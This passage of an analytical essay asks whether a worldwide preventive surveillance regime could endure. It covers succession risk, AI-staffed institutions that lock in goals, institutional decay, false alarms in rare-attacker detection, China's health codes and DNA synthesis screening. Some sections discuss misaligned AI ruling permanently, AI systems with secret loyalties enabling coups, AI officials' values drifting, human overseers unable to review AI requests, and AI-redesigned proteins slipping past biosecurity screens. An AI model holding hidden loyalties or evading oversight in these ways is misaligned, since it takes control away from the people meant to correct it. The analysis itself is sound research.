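Even a small risk at each succession adds up over a long enough period. Leaders in the 2022 study who were at least 65 and had already ruled for 20 years ruled for a median of 30 years in total. If a new ruler took over every 30 years, a regime would go through about three successions in a century and 33 in a millennium. The table shows how often it would survive them all if successions were the only danger.

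| Chance of surviving each succession | After 3 | After 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 76% (all regimes, five years after the death) | 44% | 0.01% |
| 94% (regimes with strong institutions) | 83% | 13% |
| 99.7% (hypothetical) | 99% | 91% |

Succession is thus a modest danger over a century and a severe one over Caplan's thousand years. The first two rows come from national governments with neighbors, and a world government might do better. But to be reasonably sure of lasting a millennium, it could let only about one in 300 successions fail, and the best rate in the data is about one in 17.

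### Institutions staffed by AI

A government could also avoid the problem by relying on staff who never need replacing. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think an institution run by such AI could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

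They discuss four things that have destabilized governments in the past. One is foreign intervention, which includes both invasion and the demoralizing neighbors Caplan describes. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. This matters for preventive surveillance because it suggests that a ban on a weapon can last a long time if nobody outside the ban's reach has the weapon, and a world government would have no outsiders.

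Aging and death are another source of instability, though medicine might eliminate them for humans. Finnveden and colleagues cite Sandberg's four-year estimate and leave open how much aging matters. Their argument doesn't depend on an immortal dictator, because AI systems don't age and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins.

New technologies and ways of organizing society can also favor new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once people had invented every major technology. They might stop mattering earlier if one coalition is already dominant and has as many loyal AI workers as it wants, because a new invention would then be unlikely to help a weak rival overtake it.

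The remaining source is internal rebellion. Rebels have usually needed soldiers or officials to join them or stand aside, and AI systems in those jobs might never do either. If most dictators fall to insiders, as Sandberg found, replacing those insiders with AI would do far more to keep a regime in power than curing old age would.

### Keeping the same goals

An institution that lasts for centuries needs some way to preserve its original purpose. Written rules leave gaps. The Bible doesn't mention gene editing, for example, and nobody can ask the people who wrote it. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could store whole minds instead, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that had discussed many hard cases with the founders. Officials could then question these minds about cases the founders never considered.

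Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly. The simplest method is to store several copies and go by the majority. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of seven about 0.00003 percent. A fire or meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies around the world and replace any it lost.

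But the AI systems' values could change even if the data is preserved perfectly, because the systems have to keep learning to do their work. Suppose an AI analyst has spent ten years reading reports about possible pathogen makers. It might have come to see a whole religious group as dangerous, or to think the search pointless.

One remedy is to reset the analyst often to an earlier state that testers have thoroughly checked. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them discuss the decision. Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and have any that seemed to be drifting reset. Testers could also put copies in realistic simulated crises to see how they behave.

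If AI systems drift in random directions, a majority vote cancels out most of their errors, for the same reason that seven independent keyholders are safer than one official. Both safeguards depend on members failing independently, and a thousand copies with the same hidden flaw would all vote the same way. Giving the copies different experiences would help only if the flaw came from experience rather than from the original design.

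Finnveden and colleagues accept that some arguments or discoveries might reliably unsettle the AI systems. A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from such ideas, stop work in philosophy, or even halt technological progress. A halt could also appeal to a preventive surveillance regime because it would prevent new weapons.

### What the argument assumes

The scheme depends on AI systems that reliably pursue the institution's goals. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build them. They thought the problem was easier in this case than in general, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods that a company with competitors could not. They expected that if people deployed powerful AI without solving the problem, misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world, and its rule would also be permanent.

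The argument also assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and gaining that dominance is most of the political difficulty. Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, and thought modern communications would keep any country from monopolizing a breakthrough long enough to subjugate the rest. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, describes the path to lasting totalitarian rule as a series of unlikely steps, beginning with control over a large part of the world. But governments that built a worldwide preventive surveillance regime for safety would already have taken part of that first step, and anyone seeking totalitarian power would only need to take over what they had built.

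Dominance would also have to be affordable. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which one AI system watches each person full-time. In 2022, computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. That comes to about $88,000 a year for each person, or some $700 trillion for eight billion people, several times world GDP. To reach Bostrom's illustrative $140 a year, the price would have to fall about 630-fold. At the historical rates Finnveden and colleagues cite, 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, that would take 11 to 36 years. They think much lighter monitoring would probably be enough, as long as it reliably stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. Their main worry is hacking, because an attack that would do limited damage in a divided world might bring down a centralized one.

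The claim is about what is feasible rather than what is likely. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, since an institution could last that long without any progress. They are less sure about trillions of years, partly because of possible encounters with aliens. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), expecting competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Both limits are too distant to matter on a scale of centuries.

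One reason to expect lock-in eventually is that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave will almost certainly enter one in the end. At 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative chance is 63 percent after 1,000 years. The argument is weakest in assuming that the yearly chance stays fixed, because people who saw the danger might reduce it. It also doesn't show which permanent state would come first, and extinction is one possibility.

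### Later work at Forethought

*Persistent Path-Dependence*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, revisits the likelihood of lock-in for Forethought, the research group that also hosts *AGI and Lock-In*. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, meaning how much possible futures differ in how good they are, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists several of these causes, including institutions that AGI enforces, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings. MacAskill is not very confident that any of these will happen, and the one-third estimate is a personal judgment, not the output of a model.

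Other work there concerns how a small group could become dominant. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them, that AI systems could have secret loyalties, and that a few people could get exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. In an interview that Qureshi wrote up, Hadshar adds that power could become extremely concentrated without any coup. Checks and balances developed over centuries to restrain officials who work at human speed, and they may not restrain a government with a vast and much faster AI workforce. Five human keyholders could hardly examine a million AI requests a day, so they would have to approve most of them unread or leave the job to other AI systems.

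Dominance might also come from control of a single bottleneck. In a conversation that Forethought published, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity. They also discuss whether the United States could use that lead to shut rivals out of space, and how rivals might fight back, for example by jamming. A lead in launches is still far from the uncontested dominance that *AGI and Lock-In* assumes, but a country might try to use it to get there.

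The same methods could also preserve limits on power. Finnveden and colleagues' examples of goals that AI could preserve include a ban on weapons of mass destruction and a requirement that people make major decisions democratically. An institution could resist every change except those made by vote. Whether a permanent regime was tyrannical would depend on who wrote its rules and whether anyone captured the system before the AI staff took over.

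The founders might also get the rules wrong. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among ways to keep options open. A surveillance treaty could, for instance, expire after 20 years unless its members voted to renew it. With human staff, enforcing the expiry date depends on whether powerful officials are willing to give up their jobs. AI staff that reliably followed the founding rules would shut the system down on that date, provided nobody had been able to change the rules in the meantime.

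## The case that it would decay

Even if nobody captured the system, changed its rules or shut it down, it could slowly stop working. Engineers would have to adapt it to every new device, weapon and law, and after a century these changes might depend on each other in so many ways that nobody would risk altering them.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson asks whether a world government would improve with time, as some systems do, or decay, as others do. Large software programs nearly always decay. Programmers add features haphazardly, so parts that were once separate come to depend on each other. Each further change then takes more work, and people make fewer of them. Reorganizing the code restores some flexibility for a while, but programmers usually end up discarding it and starting again. Legal codes tangle in much the same way, though a ruler can sometimes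 simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law.

Firms also grow more slowly as they age, yet an industry with many competing firms keeps innovating. Organisms die, but the biosphere keeps accumulating new forms of life. Both renew themselves because newcomers replace members that have become too rigid. Industries lose much of this ability when a few firms dominate them, or when governments coordinate intrusive regulation worldwide, as Hanson thinks they did with nuclear power.

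A single global surveillance system would have no competitors, so if its pathogen detectors fell ten years behind, there would be no better system to copy. Caplan thought that a world government could stagnate safely for the same reason. Hanson's argument suggests that the stagnation might get steadily worse, though he puts it as a question and doesn't estimate how fast. He also asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. If so, that is another reason to keep the list of forbidden acts short, since each addition ties the system to more laws, databases and agencies.

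Splitting the system among independent countries might restore some competition. But Hanson argues in *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Overcoming Bias) that policies already converge without a world government, because the elites who set them share one culture. Thirty national systems that used the same software and followed the same guidelines could grow rigid together.

Decay offers some protection against a government with bad goals, and Hanson also worries that a competent world government might not decay. *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, discusses futarchy, a form of government he invented in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose policies. He thinks a world government of any existing type probably wouldn't last long, but a futarchy might be competent enough to endure. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep its residents content, it could suppress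 all rivals while humanity shrank comfortably toward extinction.

In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson shares Caplan's fear that a world government without rivals could preserve itself even if it did harm. But he argues that such a government would also inspire less loyalty, because nations often unite against outsiders, and that it would probably promise too much and underestimate local complaints. He expects a first attempt at world government to end badly. A surveillance regime would at least have an enemy in the apocalyptic residual, though most people would never see it.

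### How premodern states aged

Hanson later added a study of past states to the post on rot. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023) examined the lifespans of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. They used survival analysis, a method from medical research, to estimate how a state's risk of ending changes with age.

The risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then leveled off. In an article that the Bangladesh Post reprinted as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), the researchers report the same pattern in a second database of 291 societies, and also when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. An earlier study of only 42 empires had found a constant risk. Scheffer told Resource, for *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), that the form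 of government made very little difference. (The headline is misleading, because 200 years is the age at which the risk stops rising.)

The leveling off makes very long survival much more likely. In an invented example, a state's yearly risk starts at 0.2 percent, climbs steadily to 0.6 percent over 200 years and then stays there. About 45 percent of such states reach the age of 200, and one in 270 reaches 1,000. If the risk kept climbing at the same pace, only about one in 160,000 would reach 1,000. So states have no fixed maximum age, and a few can last for a very long time. But permanence would require the risk to keep falling, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", and on average the risk for these states shows no sign of doing so.

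The data also count against the popular idea that the longer a human institution has lasted, the longer it can expect to continue. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting collapse, traces this idea to Nassim Taleb. During their first two centuries, however, states could expect less remaining time as they grew older.

The plateau is harder to interpret. If some states are sturdier than others, the fragile ones end first, and the average risk among the survivors can level off even while each state's risk keeps rising. This sorting can't explain the initial rise, because it pushes the average risk down. Gaps in the record might explain part of that rise, since a state that fell after five years is less likely to have left enough evidence to enter a database.

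The larger problem is that the data count very different events as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes complete collapses, coups that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne, and Rome's change from a republic to an empire. A new dynasty might keep the surveillance system running, and what happened to the Roman republic looks more like capture than decay. The study is therefore good evidence that political arrangements rarely last, but weak evidence that people escape coercion when one ends.

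Larger states don't seem to have lasted longer. Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, estimates that states lasted 326 years on average, but that empires larger than a million square kilometers lasted only 155. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of farming states in the Old World, in which rivals conquer about 70 percent of states and the rest break down from within. The largest empires, which few rivals can successfully invade, all break down from within. So a government with no foreign enemies could still fall. But in the model, internal breakdown happens when a growing elite outgrows the positions available to it, and AI officials would not have children who expected jobs.

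### Why hierarchies fail

Scheffer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, several causes of aging in states, which *Why civilizations collapse* (2024) summarizes. Farming can exhaust the soil while the population grows. Wealth tends to collect in a small elite, which makes decisions for its own benefit and responds slowly to danger. More people compete for elite positions while wages fall, and a more complex society costs more to run. A self-serving elite and rising running costs could also weaken an automated regime, though soil exhaustion would not affect its data centers.

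Aging societies may also show warning signs before they collapse. Populations in early farming societies in Europe and Pueblo societies in the American Southwest took longer to recover from shocks such as droughts before their societies collapsed. Managers of a surveillance system could look for a similar sign. If engineers once restored a failed network in a day and now need a month, the system is probably losing resilience, even if it has not yet missed an attack.

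Kemp has since developed a fuller theory in *Goliath's Curse*, which uses the word "Goliath" for a society built on hierarchies in which some people dominate others, ultimately through violence. Wismayer's profile of Kemp, *Humanity's Endgame*, describes three conditions that allow such societies to form. Rulers need resources that they can easily see, steal and store, such as grain. They also need weapons that a small group can monopolize, and subjects who cannot easily leave.

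In Kemp's account, elites then compete for status and extract more and more from everyone else. They come to care mainly about staying in power, so they handle a drought or a rebellion badly, and the society collapses under a shock it might once have survived. One of Kemp's examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement in what is now Turkey, where people lived as near equals for about a thousand years. Inequality then doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later the site was empty.

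The evidence that inequality causes collapse is weaker than the number of examples suggests. All the premodern states in question eventually ended, and most were very unequal, so inequality would precede most collapses even if it caused none of them. A better test would compare the states that collapsed with equally unequal states that survived similar shocks.

A worldwide surveillance regime would fit the third condition unusually well. Kemp points out in an interview on The Great Simplification (2025) that rulers have to negotiate with people who can leave, and nobody could leave a system that covered the planet. By Kemp's reasoning, its rulers would become more extractive and then more fragile. But they would also learn of rebellions earlier than any Roman emperor did. Kemp takes seriously the possibility that algorithmic systems could crush democracy, a future he calls the "Silicon Goliath".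 His theory gives a better explanation of why such rulers would govern badly than of how anyone would remove them.

### When prevention works

A system could also lose support because it succeeded. If it stops every attack, the public sees its cost and its cameras but not the disasters it prevented. Suppose someone attempts mass destruction once a year and the system stops 99 percent of attempts. The chance of 30 years without a catastrophe is then 74 percent, compared with 100 percent if nobody were making any attempts. A citizen who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should, after 30 quiet years, still put the chance that the threat is real at about 43 percent. Those years are therefore only slight evidence against the threat, but a politician looking for savings could easily present them as proof that there is none.

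The agency could publicize the plots it had stopped, but outsiders would struggle to judge whether a man arrested in his garage would have killed anyone, and the agency would have an interest in exaggerating. If the system deterred some people from trying, the agency would have fewer arrests to show.

Pandemic preparedness has the same problem. Governments have repeatedly spent money after a scare and cut it when the fear faded. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, the US government gave state and local health departments about $940 million for emergency preparedness in 2002. By 2020 the yearly amount was about $675 million, or roughly half as much after inflation. In 2006, amid fears of bird flu, California spent about $200 million on mobile hospitals and medical supplies, including about 50 million respirator masks. The state stopped paying for upkeep in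 2011 to save less than $6 million a year. By the time Covid-19 arrived, it had given away much of the equipment and let the masks expire.

Canada neglected a monitoring system in a similar way. Its Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which searched the world's news for outbreaks, picked up early signs of SARS in 2002 but stopped issuing alerts in May 2019. Its analysts noticed the first reports from Wuhan that December, but the network issued no alert.

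Voters give politicians little reason to fund prevention. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

People correct this kind of neglect only because they survive the next disaster and spend money again. If a single pathogen could kill billions, there might be nobody left to do so. Smaller attacks or alarming near misses could renew support for surveillance, but a system that worked very well would allow few of them.

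One solution is to guarantee the money in advance, for instance through a treaty that sets aside a fixed share of each country's tax revenue. AI staff could then run the system for a century without anyone having to vote to fund it. But the yearly budget vote is one of the simplest ways for a legislature to shut down a system it no longer trusts, so removing that vote to protect the system from neglect also makes it easier to entrench.

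### Coercion without protection

A regime could rot without collapsing. Hanson notes that although older firms grow more slowly, their chance of dying does not seem to depend on age. Unlike a firm, which has to keep its customers, a world government could go on collecting taxes however badly it performed.

Automation would remove only some causes of decay. Software becomes rigid partly because rewriting it takes so much human labor, and AI programmers could make it easy to start over. Error correction could keep the founders' goals intact, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, but a perfect copy of the original detector would still miss a weapon invented later. Tim Lenton said in a Washington State University press release that some past societies got through crises and lived much longer, but "they had to reinvent themselves in the ...". That might be difficult for a regime designed to resist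 change.

The system's ability to protect people would probably decay faster than its ability to control them. To find someone making a pathogen, the software has to recognize techniques that may not have existed when engineers built it. Real cases are so rare that a faulty detector could go unnoticed for decades. Tracking a ruler's critics requires much less new science, and a ruler would use that ability every day. If the system failed to predict a protest, the ruler would find out the same day and order repairs.

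Even a modest decline in protection would be dangerous. With one attempt a year, a system that stops 99 percent of attempts fails about once a century. If its success rate slips to 90 percent, it fails about once a decade, though daily life under surveillance would feel the same.

American airports are a mild example. In 2015 the press reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The checkpoints had lost most of their ability to stop a careful attacker, if they ever had it, but passengers still had to submit to the search.

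If the vulnerability still exists, a regime that can still coerce people but can no longer protect them is worse than either a permanent regime that works or a collapse. A permanent regime that worked would take away people's freedom but keep them alive. A collapse would leave them exposed, but they would know it, and they could build a new system or rush to develop vaccines and other defenses. Under the decayed regime, people would be both unfree and exposed, and many would believe they were safe and see little reason to pay for other defenses. The rulers would have a strong motive to hide the failure, since protection was their justification for ruling, and they could arrest an engineer who revealed it. If oppression also creates people who want to destroy civilization, as Ćirković argues, the number of attackers would grow while detection got worse.

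A ruler has one good reason to prevent this decay, which is that a pathogen could kill the ruler too. But self-interest helps only if the ruler learns that the detectors are failing, and subordinates who fear punishment may report that all is well. Regular mock attacks by independent testers would expose the problem. After the airport test results became public, the government replaced the screening agency's acting head within days. A ruler who controlled the press and the testers could suppress such results, and might never ask for the tests.

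## Can monitoring find very rare attackers without too many false alarms?

Mock attacks would show how often the detectors miss a plot, but not how often they accuse innocent people. Both errors can make a surveillance regime unstable. A false positive, an innocent person or act flagged as a threat, takes up officers' time and gives somebody a grievance. Millions of them would make the real alerts hard to find and leave many people wanting the system gone. A missed attacker could discredit the system in a day, because stopping attackers is its only justification. Adjusting a detector to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other, and the choice is hardest when attackers are very rare.

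### A hundred innocents for every attacker

Bostrom's guess of one attacker per million people gives 8,000 attackers among eight billion. Suppose a test flags 99 percent of attackers and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 attackers but also about 80 million innocent people, so a flagged person would have about a one in 10,000 chance of being an attacker. If officers spent ten minutes on each alert, they would need about 1.7 million eight-hour shifts to check them all.

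Testing the flagged people again with a second, independent test that is also 99 percent accurate cuts the number of innocent people flagged to about 800,000, or roughly 100 for each attacker found. Bostrom thinks the public might accept that ratio after losing a few cities. He also mentions a policy of jailing anyone who seems, on unreliable evidence, to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. People flagged by both tests have a 0.97 percent chance of being attackers, just below that threshold. In a milder version, the government would only bar people above the threshold from buying the equipment and materials for the weapon.

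But each test also clears some attackers, so acting only against people who fail both would miss about 160 of the 8,000. If each of those could destroy a city, the result would still be a catastrophe, and a single attacker with a sufficiently deadly pathogen would be enough. If the government instead acted against everyone who failed at least one test, it would miss only about one attacker but flag 160 million innocent people.

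These figures optimistically assume that the tests err independently. A vaccine researcher who works late with dangerous viruses might look suspicious both on camera and in purchase records. If the second test repeated 10 percent of the first test's false alarms, the tests would flag more than 1,000 innocent people for each attacker found. The figures also assume that all 8,000 attackers are plotting at once. With one attempt a year, two tests of the whole population would flag 800,000 innocent people to find one attacker.

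Repeated scans could make this much worse. If the two tests ran every day with independent errors, they would flag nearly 290 million different people in a year. To flag no more than 100 innocent people per attacker, even with 8,000 attackers to find each year, the system could wrongly flag each person at most once every 10,000 years on average.

In practice many errors would repeat. Software that misclassified a home brewer's equipment as a pathogen laboratory would probably do so every morning, and officers would need to clear the brewer only once. Repetition also helps to catch attackers. Someone who needs two months to prepare gives a daily scan 60 chances. If each scan had a 10 percent chance of detecting the attacker, the chance of escaping all 60 would be about 0.2 percent. Continuous monitoring could therefore use a much stricter threshold for each day's alarm than a single test could.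 Repetition would not help against an attacker who has found a blind spot, because the scan would miss the same thing every day.

### The calibration dilemma

Governments already face a version of this problem when they search for political opponents. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls it "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold for action. If the threshold is low, the government punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, but if it is high, the government misses real opponents. Having people check every alert prevents some wrongful punishment, but the alerts pile up and the government loses the speed that made AI attractive.

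The two political scientists think better AI can shift this trade-off but never remove it. One reason is that when attackers are very rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms for each attacker found. Another is that once people know which words, routes or contacts attract attention, they avoid them, so software trained on their past behavior predicts their current behavior poorly. Officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors demand stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell the software also have reasons to overstate its accuracy.

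Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the result to be "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control at sensitive moments, provokes anger and then abruptly loosens it. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which used a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, provides some evidence for the anger. It found that people who learned more about digital control supported it much less, and that the effect was stronger for surveillance than for censorship.

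### China's health codes

Their main example is the health code, which China introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic. An app used people's locations, symptoms and contacts to give each person a green, yellow or red code. People needed a green code to use public transport or enter a shop, and those with a yellow or red code had to be tested and quarantined.

During an outbreak in Chengdu in November 2021, the authorities set a very low threshold for flagging people. They used phone data to find everyone who had spent more than ten minutes in the same 800-meter square as an infected person in the previous 14 days. Li, Li and colleagues report in *Epidemic history investigation* that this flagged 82,000 people within four hours and eventually more than 450,000. Of these, 27 were infected, or one in about 17,000. Everyone flagged had to stay at home until they had tested negative twice in three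 days.

Li and colleagues, doctors in Chengdu, consider this a success. The outbreak was over in three weeks, and later tests of the whole city found no further infections. They also warn that flagging too many people could overwhelm the staff. The system already needed a lot of labor. *Red, Yellow, Green* (Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, 2023) mentions a project that recruited more than 16,000 "community data workers", a number that grew greatly during the pandemic. It also describes residents and administrators finding ways around codes that had unexpectedly turned yellow.

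Chengdu could tolerate so many false alarms because a cheap swab test resolved each one within days. A swab test can't detect whether somebody intends to release a pathogen, so a preventive surveillance regime would often have to clear people by investigating them, which is slower and more intrusive.

Officials also used the codes against bank depositors. In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings, and in June many of the customers planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, the codes of 1,317 depositors turned red, including 446 who were already in the city. The authorities punished five officials but did not explain how they had obtained the banks' customer data. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*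 (2022) describes more depositors reporting red codes three weeks later.

Greater accuracy would not have helped the depositors, because the officials had picked out the people they intended to target, but for an improper reason. The case is better evidence about capture than about false positives. The two can be confused, since someone with a red code could not easily tell whether the cause was a virus, a faulty phone signal or an official's decision.

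The codes lost most of their importance in December 2022. After protests in many cities in late November, the government reduced testing and lockdowns on December 7 and stopped requiring a green code in most public places. It shut down the national travel-tracking app a few days later, but DW's *China ends use of COVID travel tracking app* (2022) reported that most people were still using similar local apps.

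Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this reversal as a clear case of whiplash, but false alarms were probably not the main cause. In *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, Pei (2023) gives more weight to the policy's cost and to the Omicron variant, which was spreading despite the controls. Pei attributes about 229 billion yuan ($33 billion) of extra health spending in 2022 to the policy, and manufacturing had shrunk for four months in a row. Xi Jinping began signaling a gradual relaxation on November 10, and Pei thinks the protests turned it into a sudden one. In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Communist Party newspaper, gave the protests a larger role but, like Pei, said they sped up the change.

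China tolerated enormous numbers of false alarms for nearly three years, and abandoned the system when it was expensive and no longer worked. This suggests that missed attackers and high costs might threaten a preventive surveillance regime more than false alarms would. But this is only one case, in a country where people could not vote the government out.

The argument about distorted data has stronger support. Reported infections fell around the time of the party congress in October 2022, either because local officials tightened restrictions or because the health commission understated the figures. The commission reported only 4,128 cases on December 23, which it later identified as the peak of the wave. Officials had done little to prepare for reopening, because stocking up on fever medicine might have looked disloyal. China's chief epidemiologist estimated that 80 percent of the population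 caught the virus within about six weeks.

A preventive surveillance regime might also swing from strict controls to loose ones. People may think it reasonable to jail a hundred innocent people for each plotter in the year after an attack, but outrageous after thirty years without one. If the government then loosened its controls as abruptly as China did while the weapon was still cheap, the public would immediately be exposed to attack.

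### How much better AI would help

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that every imperfect detector involves a trade-off. But the severity of that trade-off depends on how well the evidence separates attackers from everyone else, so their claim that it will always be severe doesn't follow.

Suppose a detector gives everyone a suspicion score, and the scores of attackers and innocents form two bell curves of the same width. The table compares two such detectors. The ordinary one is the 99 percent test from before, and the better one puts the centers of the two curves 50 percent farther apart. Each row uses a stricter threshold than the one above it.

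| Innocents flagged | Attackers missed by the ordinary detector | Attackers missed by the better detector |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 80 | Fewer than 1 |
| 800,000 | 1,400 | 4 |
| 8,000 | 4,300 | 100 |

Both detectors miss more attackers as the threshold rises, but the better one can flag 10,000 times fewer innocent people than the ordinary one while missing about as many attackers. The table also shows that adding a second independent test works better than raising the threshold, which adds no new evidence. Two independent tests flag 800,000 innocent people and miss 160 attackers, while a single test with its threshold raised to flag the same number of innocent people misses 1,400 attackers.

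The bell curves overstate how accurate the better detector would be. A few thousand scientists work with dangerous pathogens for good reasons, and they would look far more like attackers than the curves imply. More computing power can't distinguish these scientists from attackers who behave identically.

Monitoring may separate weapon makers from other people more easily than it separates dissidents. Dissidents can continue their dissent in coded language or in person, and people with no history of protest can join a crowd on impulse, as many Iranians did despite the cameras. Anyone who wants to make a pathogen has to obtain biological material and work on it for some time, and changing the plan to avoid detection may make the weapon harder to build. But this depends on the technology. With Bostrom's hypothetical easy nuclear bomb, only the way someone put household materials together would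 look unusual.

### Watching materials instead of people

If a weapon does need something distinctive, a government could monitor its supply and leave most people alone. Suppose a weapon requires a product that only a million people buy each year. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people would flag about 10,000 innocent buyers, compared with 80 million people if everyone in the world were tested. Retesting the flagged buyers with a second, independent test of the same accuracy would reduce the false alarms to about 100.

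Synthetic DNA is the best-developed case. Laboratories order it from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes an assessment of more than 200 other possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets. None looked as promising. Owning a pipette reveals almost nothing about a person's intentions, while an order for smallpox genes reveals a good deal. Only about 200 companies make DNA as long as a gene. (The essay's authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening, so they have an interest in the answer.)

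False alarms seem manageable in DNA synthesis screening. Baum, Berlips and colleagues tested their free system, SecureDNA, on more than 150,000 real orders (*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, 2024). It refused 0.41 percent of them, and every refused sequence was closely related to a real hazard. Since the test produced no refusals of unrelated sequences, the true rate of such errors is probably below one in 50,000 orders. Baum and colleagues estimated that the system would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

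Most of those orders would presumably come from scientists doing legitimate work, so for a surveillance regime they would still be false positives. But a scientist could resolve one by showing a permit, which is almost as easy as Chengdu's swab. The design also hides both the customer's order and the list of hazards, and splits the key among several servers using Adi Shamir's method. It is a working example of structured transparency, though for a much easier task than interpreting video.

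Finding every dangerous order is harder. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign hazardous proteins, and thousands of the new versions passed the screening software. According to GlobalSpec, the updated software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous ones. Nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would work. This is the contest between detection and evasion that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, except that here the changes that evade detection may also stop the protein from working as a weapon.

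AI can also reduce missed threats and false alarms at the same time. *CRC-Screen* (2026) tested software on families of toxins it had not seen before. When set to catch nearly all of them, a screen based only on similarity to known sequences also flagged every harmless sequence. A combined screen, which added a panel of five language models and another measure of similarity, missed nothing and raised no false alarms in nine of ten families. This is strong evidence that better AI can do more than trade one kind of error for the other, but the test was far too small to establish error rates as low as one in a million.

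The larger weakness is that many companies don't screen at all. Baum and colleagues note that members of an industry group that screens voluntarily handle an estimated 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis. Yet *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found publicly identifiable screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers. The new US policy covers only federally funded research (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Independent testers have also found companies that claimed to screen but did it badly, so autocrats aren't the only ones who get distorted reports.

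IFP's goal for 2030 is for more than 80 percent of companies to screen orders and for 90 percent of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly those percentages were reached and a buyer chose a company at random, the chance of stopping a dangerous order would be about 72 percent. IFP expects deterrence to prevent many of the remaining attempts, because a buyer who can't tell which companies screen risks an investigation with every order. This might deter even people who are ready to die, since an arrest before the attack would make their sacrifice pointless. Even with deterrence, screening would fall well short of the very high reliability that Bostrom's preventive policing requires.

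*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that laboratory machines that print DNA bypass suppliers' checks unless manufacturers build screening into them. *Building Barricades* (2026) suggests looking for suspicious combinations of chemicals, equipment and protective gear. That could supply the independent second test that the arithmetic shows is needed, but someone would have to link purchases from many shops, which begins to resemble watching people again.

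There is much less evidence on screening the use of AI. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes a check on AI agents that design changes to genomes. The check blocks a dangerous design before the agent can release instructions for making it. It classified all eight test designs as expected, but its developers had written its rules with those eight in mind and did not measure its error rates on new designs. Monitoring computing power would be even less informative, because people can use the same chips to design a vaccine or a toxin. Large data centers are easy to find, but someone can run a downloaded model on a private machine without the model's maker seeing what it does.

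Bostrom recommends starting with targeted measures of this kind, such as tracking key materials and monitoring work in certain laboratories, but warns that they might protect us only temporarily. IFP also describes DNA screening as a way to gain time for vaccines and other defenses. If those arrived soon enough, no government would need to scan eight billion people for pathogen makers. If a weapon could be made from glass, metal and batteries, watching suppliers would not help, and a government that wanted to stop it would have to watch everyone.

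## Do states with heavy surveillance last longer?

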